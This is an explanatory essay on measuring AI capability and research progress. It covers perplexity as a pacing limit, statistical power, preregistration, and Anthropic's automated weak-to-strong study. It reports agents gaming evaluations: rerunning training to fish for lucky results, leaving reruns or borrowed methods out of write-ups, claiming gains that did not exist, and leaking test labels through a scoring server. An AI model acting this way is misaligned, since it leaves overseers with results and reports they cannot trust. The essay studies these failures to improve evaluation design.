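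Epoch also ran a separation check on one of its own tests, in which models play the game Slay the Spire. The game is almost a decade old, so a high score could come from strategy guides in the training data. Epoch therefore had the models play the sequel, which came out in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the model wasn't relying only on training data about the original.

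### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, a dispute began over a proxy with much higher stakes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

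Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages them:

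log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model has read "I" and the sentence continues "really like chocolate". It gives "really" a probability of 1/8, "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss. The perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

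OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. By November 2026, the value was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so perplexity had fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1 since GPT-3.5.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Pachocki's reasons. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, when it learns from rewards to solve problems and act as an assistant. They could therefore stop before the riskier stage began.

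Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. The main objection concerns coverage: perplexity leaves out everything that a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心 reports these figures:

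| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan wrote that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. This is a serious problem for a limit meant to keep capabilities from exceeding some level.

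Whether perplexity is a bad measure depends on the construct. Pachocki describes the other methods of AI development as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. On that view, the construct is the strength of the pretrained model, and reinforcement learning should not affect a good measure of it. Kaplan wants to measure what the finished system can do. The table supports both positions, but a limit on dangerous capabilities has to apply to finished systems, so Kaplan's construct suits the purpose better.

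### How well perplexity tracks capability

Loss and capability agree more closely in Anthropic's own figures than in Kaplan's examples. 机器之心 gives both a loss and a capability score for seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. Ranking the models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by capability, except that one neighboring pair is swapped. But later models are better at almost everything, and ranking these seven by month matches the capability order about as well.

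A larger comparison tries to separate the two effects. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted this equation:

capability score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement remained when perplexity was held fixed. Ivanov infers that a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models. Ivanov acknowledges that this condition is doubtful. Under a cap, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning than the makers of these 19 models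 did, and progress might slow by less than half.

OpenAI tested its models only on code, and newer models train on more code, so their improvement on code might not reflect improvement on other text. Ivanov calculated perplexity separately on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three results correlated strongly, and the choice among them made little difference to the main finding.

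Perplexity does less well on separation, because it also depends on technical choices unrelated to ability. One is how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, with a negative logarithm of 120, but one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their log-perplexities are 1.2 and 1.5, although they predict the passage equally well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing both totals by the same number of tokens. Companies also use different test data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's measure and GPT-4o had 0.904 on OpenAI's, so these numbers don't show which predicts text better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset, which would remove much of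 the difficulty.

The evidence on whether perplexity predicts ability is mixed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The Epoch index has not sped up nearly as much. The two scales need not change at the same rate, but a limit would be easier to set if a given drop in perplexity always meant a similar gain in ability. The philosopher Toby Ord raised the concern that the faster fall in perplexity could be partly an artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test data is small.

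Perplexity can suggest that new abilities are coming, but it doesn't show which ones. Du and colleagues (2024) describe abilities that appear only once loss has fallen far enough, and conclude that researchers cannot predict all of a model's abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.7, but this forecast would be hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify any particular ability. Pachocki lists perplexity's distance from practical tests among the proposal's weaknesses, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, the progress made outside pretraining, and the lack of a known limit on how low perplexity can go.

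### Making it a limit

The argument so far treats perplexity as something people only observe. A binding limit based on perplexity would give developers a reason to make their models score worse on it, and Kaplan argues that they would lose almost nothing by doing so. For example, they could change the training schedule or add a second training goal, and reinforcement learning might still produce an equally good product, since customers do not pay for low perplexity. By contrast, a company that wanted a lower score on a broad capability index would have to weaken its product or lie about it.

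Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single such token in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. They expect competent auditors to catch anything so blatant, but think changes with an innocent explanation, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, are a harder problem. They still support a limit on perplexity, preferably alongside other measures, because they expect it to slow development and think people could amend the rules as problems appeared.

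Kaplan also fears that a cap would push companies toward smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which could make the resulting models less safe. In automated audits of recent Claude models, misaligned behavior declined as the pretrained model got stronger, from a score of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But the audits covered only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being evaluated, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing down their reasoning.

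The two proposals overlap. Pachocki wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, alongside a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The index covers finished systems, which perplexity does not. But it is made of benchmarks, so it can have the weaknesses that Bean and colleagues found, and its makers have to keep adding harder tests as models reach top scores on the old ones.

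## Stating in advance what counts as success

Even with a good measure, researchers still have to decide which results would answer the question. Suppose a language model gets 60% of the questions on a test right, and a researcher asks an agent for a training method that does better. The agent finds one that scores 63%. Whether it has succeeded depends on the baseline, how much scores vary by chance, how many methods the agent tried and how much computing power each used. People can judge these factors more fairly before they see the result, because afterwards it is tempting to make choices that make the result look better.

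### The baseline

A new method can look good only because the old one was badly tuned or was tested differently. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which agents tried to train a small language model to a fixed level of loss in as few steps as possible. A well-tuned baseline had an accepted result of 3,250 steps on a public leaderboard, but it needed 3,290 under the company's stricter test, so the agents started from 3,290.

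The choice of baseline hardly matters for the best agent. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which is 82% of the way from 3,290 to the human record of 2,600, or 81% of the way from 3,250. It matters more for Kimi K2.7, which only reached 3,240. That is 7% of the way from 3,290 but less than 2% of the way from 3,250. The fairer baseline is 3,290, because the agents' results also had to pass the stricter test.

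### How small a gain the test can detect

The researcher also has to decide what size of gain would matter. A one-point gain in accuracy may be worth having if the new method is free, but not if it doubles the cost of training. This decision determines how large the test must be.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A different sample would have produced a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how large such differences typically are. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, then:

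standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 questions and 60% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. If two methods are tested on separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between them is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so a measured gain of 3 points is compatible with anything from a 6.6-point loss to a 12.6-point gain.

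To find out how many questions would be enough, the researcher chooses the power of the experiment, which is its chance of detecting a real gain of a given size. A common choice is 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For a 3-point gain, each method then needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200 questions

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 comes from the target power, and each 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4. With only 200 questions per method, the power is about 9%. Because the formula divides by the square of the gain, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many questions.

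The researcher needs fewer questions if both methods answer the same ones. Both will tend to do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, and this shared variation cancels out when the researcher compares their scores question by question. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 2,100 questions are enough. The agent can also answer each question several times and average the results, but this reduces only the randomness in the model's answers. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that four answers per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and that no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds.

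A test is less precise when its questions share material. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, one model's standard error tripled, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

These calculations are old, but people who publish benchmark scores often skip them. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for doing them, reanalyzes a public leaderboard of many models. A third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Agents seem to skip these calculations too, judging by the many underpowered experiments that Zhang and colleagues found.

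### InnovationEval

In October 2026, Epoch AI published the first results from InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper the agent has never seen. According to Owen, each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip) to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing baseline. It had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyze the results and keep going until it succeeded or gave up. It worked in a sandbox without internet access.

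The hidden standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning on code or math gives a model a single score for each attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages, and turns it into a much more detailed training signal without a separate teacher model.

Neither of the two models that didn't know the method came close to SDPO's gain over the baseline. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading and 15% on a stricter comparison, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, despite the claim in its write-up that it did.

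Epoch then tried newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but didn't mention the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the paper's score, so the agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

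InnovationEval compares agents with only one method, SDPO, which people chose to publish because it worked, so the test measures agents against a human success rather than a typical human project. *Denser neq Better* finds that SDPO can speed up specialization but can also collapse in situations unlike its training. An agent could therefore invent a more robust method and still score lower than SDPO on InnovationEval.

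### Equal resources

Sol's method made training significantly slower. The 35% figure doesn't account for this, while the 15% figure compares scores at similar elapsed times. The 15% figure also covers only the part of the method within the task's scope, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference. Either figure could be useful, since a team with scarce data and idle chips might accept slower training, but one that pays for chips by the hour would not. If the criterion doesn't specify which resource matters, an agent can report whichever figure is higher.

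Prime Intellect compared its agents in three ways, giving each model's best run the same time, the same number of experiments or the same amount of generated text. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led on all three, which is more convincing than a lead on just one.

A criterion should also say at what scale a gain has to appear. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a model design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the standard one in a small training run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. An agent that tested only small models would probably discard this design. It could also make the opposite mistake and keep a design whose advantage disappears at larger scales.

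### Repeats and the best of many runs

Both agents in InnovationEval also reran nearly identical training to catch lucky results. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its write-up.

Chance alone can produce an impressive best run. Suppose an agent tries many methods that are all exactly as good as the original, with a true accuracy of 60%, and tests each on its own 200 questions. The table gives the average score of the best one:

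| Methods tried | Standard errors above the truth | Best score, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 64% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 65% |
| 50 | 2.2 | 68% |
| 150 | 2.6 | 69% |

After 150 attempts, the agent can report a gain of about 9 points without having improved anything. This false gain is smaller if all the methods are tested on the same questions, because their scores then share some of the same random variation. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, it is about 6.5 points.

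The remedy is to let the agent search freely and then test its chosen method again on new data. Prime Intellect's agents could experiment freely, but to claim a record they had to train their recipe eight times from fixed seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a training run. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, slightly under the nominal target of 3.28. The company says this margin leaves roughly one chance in a thousand of passing by luck. That is strict for one claim, but an agent that submitted 150 recipes with a true loss of exactly 3.28 would still have about a 14% chance of getting at least one accepted. A criterion should therefore also limit the number of claims.

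Reporting the best recipe is reasonable if the aim is to find a good one, but misleading if the aim is to measure how well an agent usually does. Prime Intellect launched at least three runs for most models and continued the best one after 24 hours, so its ranking mostly shows what each model can do in a favorable run.

The researcher also has to decide how to count runs that break the rules. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Sol exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded the range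 in which it considers the test reliable.

### When to stop, and when the answer is no

An agent can also reach a false conclusion by checking a result repeatedly and stopping as soon as it looks good. If it runs an experiment in five equal batches and tests for significance at the 5% level after each, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With ten batches, it is 19%. The simplest solution is to fix the number of batches in advance and test once at the end. If stopping early would save a lot of money, the agent can instead test at the 1% level after each of five batches, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs at eight partly because agents in earlier experiments had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

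Giving up too early is the opposite error. If a single experiment has a 40% chance of detecting an approach that works, running five independent experiments reduces the chance of missing it from 60% to 8%. But if each has a 5% false-alarm rate, a useless approach has a 23% chance of passing at least one of the five. A sensible rule would require several failures before the agent drops an approach, and would treat a single success only as a reason to run a larger test. The stronger models in Prime Intellect's runs worked much like this, repeating borderline experiments on three seeds and running eight only when the evidence justified it. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed.

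Failing to find a gain isn't enough to answer "no". With 200 questions per method, the confidence interval is almost 20 points wide, so a real gain of 9 points is possible even if the measured gain is zero. If 3 points is the smallest gain that matters, the answer could be "yes" when the whole interval lies above zero, "no" when it all lies below 3, and "undecided" otherwise. With 4,200 questions per method, the interval extends about 2 points either side of the measured gain, so a measured gain of half a point would mean "no" and one of 1.5 points would mean "undecided". The agent also needs permission to report "undecided", which the TabPFN agent did not have.

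### Preregistration

Preregistration is an existing scientific practice for making these choices early. Researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. An editorial in *Neurobiology of Language* cites medicine as a precedent, where the difficulty of publishing negative findings was so serious that the US government required all large clinical trials to be registered.

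The strictest form is the registered report, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013 and over 300 journals have since adopted. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, reviewers judge the study plan before data collection begins. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. Later changes to the plan must be minor and need an editor's approval. The researchers therefore have much less reason to search for a positive result.

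Such hunting may be common. *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* found that 84% of 2,434 papers from 20 disciplines reported full or partial support for their hypothesis. Even if scientists are good at choosing hypotheses, they are unlikely to be right that often, particularly with small samples.

Parapsychology, the study of psychic powers, offers an unusually clean test of whether stating criteria in advance reduces false positives. If such powers don't exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports* compared 25 early registered reports in the field with 35 ordinary papers. In the registered reports, 8.4% of tests were significant (confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%), so chance could explain all of them. In the ordinary papers, 28.4% were significant.

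Registration also doesn't seem to make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed pairs of papers on similar topics, one of them a registered report. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigor and no different for novelty or creativity.

All of this evidence is observational. Researchers who choose to register a study may be more careful anyway, and fields differ for other reasons. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, only 10% of sports science articles were preregistered, yet just 55.5% of the articles with a hypothesis supported it, so a low rate of positive results can have other causes. A loosely worded plan also leaves researchers room for choice. When *Preregistration in practice* matched registered hypotheses in psychology with published results,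 it needed a rule for cases where several results fitted the same hypothesis. Overall, there is good evidence that registration reduces false positives, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is.

The main objection is that exploratory research can't work this way. People often learn what to ask by looking at the data, and a plan written beforehand may commit them to a bad question. Defenders of preregistration reply that it doesn't forbid exploration. Registered reports allow researchers to add unplanned analyses if they report these separately from the planned ones. Researchers can also explore one part of their data, write down a hypothesis and test it on the rest, though this leaves less data for each step.

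A lighter option is to register only predictions. According to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the shadow evaluations' coauthors recorded their predictions before their agents ran. This makes it harder for people to claim afterwards that they expected the result.

For agents, it is often enough to set the final test in advance and leave the search open, as Prime Intellect did. This works less well when exploration shows that the test itself is wrong. The researcher then has to write a new criterion and collect new data for it, because the old data prompted the change. If there is no time or money for that, the best remaining choice is to publish the result under both criteria, as Epoch did with its 35% and 15%.

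## A worked example: weak-to-strong supervision turned into one score

The question "How can people supervise AI smarter than themselves?" leaves open which people, which AI, what task and what would count as good supervision. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, was published by Anthropic in April 2026. In it, nine AI agents spent five days on a version of the question that a program could score. The researchers chose this problem because it is outcome-gradable, meaning a solution can be scored by its results without judging how it was reached. They also reported where several of their choices failed.

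### Replacing people and AI with two language models

The main substitution is older than the study. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, gave the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which people could not reliably check for safety. Nobody had such a system to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the smarter AI. Their procedure has three steps:

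1. Train the small model on correct answers to some task. It becomes the weak teacher and labels new examples, making many mistakes.
2. Train the large model on the teacher's flawed labels. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

The student might simply learn to repeat the teacher's mistakes. The hope is that it already understands the task from pretraining, so that even poor labels are enough to draw the knowledge out. Burns and colleagues measured this with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

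PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of test items right, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%, then PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student does as well as its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its teacher.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, which is close to the task Anthropic's agents later worked on.

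PGR becomes less precise as the gap between teacher and ceiling narrows. If a student gets 75% of the items right on a 1,000-item test, its score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. With a gap of 20 points, that becomes an error of 0.07 in PGR. With a gap of 5 points, the error is 0.27, which is large enough to confuse a mediocre method with a very good one. A high PGR also doesn't show that the ceiling is high. In the example above, a student with a PGR of 0.97 would still get about a fifth of the items wrong.

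### The choices that made the problem checkable

Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a model with half a billion parameters, as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion, as the student. The gap between the two is large, the teacher does better than guessing, and each training run takes less than two hours.

The researchers turned supervision into a series of judgments with two possible answers and built three datasets. In one, the model decides which of two chat replies is better. In another, it decides whether a math solution is correct, and in the third, whether a piece of code is correct. Each dataset has two test sets, one similar to the training data and one different from it. For example, models train on easy and medium coding problems and are also tested on harder ones.

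The researchers tried to remove shortcuts. In the coding data, they made correct and incorrect solutions equally common at every level of difficulty, so a model could not guess the label from how hard the problem looked. The agents then hill-climbed only on the chat data, which had proved the most resistant to shortcuts. The researchers held out the math and coding data to test whether the agents' methods worked elsewhere.

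They also removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. An agent could send its predictions to a remote server any number of times, and the server returned a PGR each time.

For a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods. Their best PGR on the chat data was 0.23.

### What the substitutions leave out

A small model makes different mistakes from a person, and its mistakes may be easier for a student model to ignore. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. If developers train such a model on human ratings, it may learn to reproduce human judgment, including the errors, instead of using its own better judgment. Today's models have had no comparable training in imitating a weaker model, so these experiments may make the problem look easier than it is.

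The strong model is also an imperfect substitute for a smarter-than-human one. Its pretraining data contains many examples of similar tasks done at a human level, so the relevant knowledge may be easy to bring out. A superhuman model's knowledge might never have appeared in any text. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by testing an image model pretrained without labels. It still did much better than the weaker model that supervised it, but image recognition is very different from the abilities that worry people.

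Choosing between two labels is only a small part of what a supervisor does. Someone overseeing an agent's work on a large codebase also has to decide what to inspect, and the agent may be trying to mislead them. Neither study tests a student that works against its teacher.

The hidden labels are a more basic departure from the original question. Researchers need these correct answers to train the ceiling model and score the student, but people supervising a smarter AI would often not have them. Without them, they could still choose a method based on its PGR in experiments like these, but they could not compute its PGR on the task they cared about.

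Datasets with answer keys also tend to be tidier than the situations they represent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods, which try to get truthful answers from a model with no labels or with labels only for easy tasks. When the instructions asked about the truth of a set of political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. On sequences of computer commands, where the task was to spot malicious ones, performance often fell further when nearly all the training examples were safe. Real monitoring data would usually have this kind of imbalance, which Wen and colleagues deliberately removed from their coding data. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods, but they did test contrast-consistent search, which looks for something like a "truth" direction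 in a model's internal activity and is used in one of the Anthropic agents' best methods.

### What the agents achieved

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, code for the researchers' baseline methods, and tools for sharing findings and code with the others. They worked for a combined 800 hours and reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat data. This cost about $18,000 in model calls and computing, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

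The agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues describe five of them:

| Method | Main idea | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution | Use the student's internal activity to judge which labels to trust, then adjust the student so that swapping the two replies swaps its verdict | 0.93 |
| Posterior labels | Estimate when the teacher is likely to be wrong and train on corrected probabilities | 0.78 |
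| Overlap density | Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student already groups them | 0.75 |
| Confidence curriculum | Train first on the labels the teacher is surest of, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Soften the labels of examples that the student barely learns from | 0.62 |

Most of these are easy to understand, although Wen and colleagues call overlap density "alien". They had worried that the agents would keep adding tricks until a method worked only on one dataset. Complexity rose at first but then stayed nearly flat while PGR continued to increase.

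The agents scored 0.97 and the two researchers 0.23, but they weren't doing the same task. The researchers tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' implementations to start from. The agents also had far more time. The researchers spent about 112 hours between them, if they worked eight-hour days. The comparison shows that, for a fairly small sum of money, the agents made progress that a week of expert tuning had not, but it doesn't show what two researchers would have achieved with 800 hours and the freedom to try anything.

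### Unintended routes to a high score

The agents also engaged in reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that does not serve its purpose. They found four main ways to raise PGR that had nothing to do with supervision.

Some agents exploited regularities in the data. On the math problems, the most common answer was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher and tell the student to choose that answer. For the coding dataset, the researchers had collected solutions from many different language models so that no single model's style would give the answer away. An agent learned to group the solutions by the model that probably wrote them, and worked out which groups had more correct solutions relative to their size.

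Others relied on luck by running the same method with many random seeds, keeping the model that scored best and using it to train the next generation of models.

The scoring service also leaked test labels. An agent could change its answer to one test item, resubmit everything and see whether the score rose. On a 1,000-item test with a 20-point gap, correcting one answer raises PGR by 0.005, which is enough to reveal the label. Agents used this method to recover the labels of the five items they were least sure of.

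Finally, agents solved some coding items directly by writing tests for the code and running them to see whether it worked. This is a good way to check code, but it uses neither the teacher nor the student, so it does not help answer how a weak supervisor can guide a stronger model. PGR is calculated only from three accuracy scores, so it does not account for how the student reached its score.

None of the researchers had predicted these hacks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

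Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, reports that the team detected and disqualified hacked entries. Detection is easier when an agent runs the code than when it benefits from a lucky seed, since a method helped by luck may otherwise be legitimate. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions essentially turned the held-out chat test set into a validation set, which developers use to choose among methods rather than to make a final judgment. Some of the 0.97 could therefore be luck, and results on other datasets are better evidence for the method.

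### What worked best when left open

The researchers fixed the score but varied how much else they specified. Their main experiment compared two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent in one team a different starting direction, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or changing the weight given to different training examples. They gave the other team no starting directions.

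The directions were short and vague. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes one that does little more than suggest combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation. Even so, the directed team improved faster and reached a higher final score. The undirected agents soon converged on a few ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, they still scored almost three times the human baseline.

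Wen and colleagues measured this convergence by sorting the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculating the Shannon entropy of the mix:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family *i*. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is about 3.2 bits. If five work on one family and four on another, it is about 1 bit, and if all nine choose the same family, it is zero. Entropy collapsed in the undirected team and held up in the directed one. This is a comparison of just one team with another, so it shows less about how large the benefit is than about why there might be one. (Diversity matters in other kinds of search too.)

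The other lessons about structure come only from development logs, and Wen and colleagues say they have not validated these lessons at full scale. One is that agents did worse with detailed ideas than with broad directions. The researchers had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but the pool leaned heavily toward self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work. Agents committed to such an idea wasted computing time on it, while agents with a broad direction could drop it after an early bad result.

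Judging from the logs, agents also seem to have done worse with a fixed workflow than without one. The researchers tried requiring agents to propose an idea, plan, write code, run a quick check, train fully and analyze the results, in that order. This pushed agents into full training before they had tested the assumption behind an idea. Without the workflow, they tended to run a small experiment first. In its summary, Anthropic writes that too much structure hurt progress "badly" but doesn't mention that the evidence is preliminary.

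The logs also showed that when a training run became numerically unstable, an agent could read the training log, fix the settings and try again. An evolutionary search, which picks and modifies ideas according to their scores, might drop the whole direction because of that one failed run. Agents also made better use of shared findings when they had copies in their own workspaces than when they had to search a remote database, because browsing the copies led them to results they would not have thought to look for.

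These lessons fit the earlier distinction between a vague method and a vague standard of success. Wen and colleagues could leave the method open because the server scored every method in the same way. This freedom also allowed the hacks, most of which were methods that nobody had thought to forbid.

### Transfer beyond the original test

The researchers applied the agents' two best methods from the chat data to math and coding, where they could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on math. It recovered only 47% on coding, though this was twice as much as the researchers had recovered with their own tuning. The second-best method recovered 75% on math but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

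The best method's success on math is good evidence that its result on the chat data wasn't just luck. But both new tests used small models and two-way judgments with clean answer keys, so they repeat most of the original substitutions.

The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat replies are more helpful. The best configuration improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this was the agents' most effective method, but the research post says it was the posterior-labels method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The research post is more specific, so it is probably right. If so, nobody has reported testing the 0.97 method at production scale.

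Posterior labels rely on the strong model having useful preferences before training. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences between pairs of replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they didn't draw those preferences out well, because they asked only for a single-token choice between A and B and didn't let the model reason first. That explanation is plausible but untested. The study has no evidence that the agents' ideas work on large models, although one failed attempt with one method doesn't show that they are useless there. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later put it mildly, saying that the result "didn't transfer cleanly".

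Model size may be part of the difficulty. Wen and colleagues note that approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones, so a search on small models could discard ideas that would work on large ones. However, a later study of ten alignment failures, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, found that its best method stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger.

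### Whether designing evaluations is now the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. They want measures that agents can "reliably hill-climb without overfitting", that is, without learning tricks that work only on that particular test.

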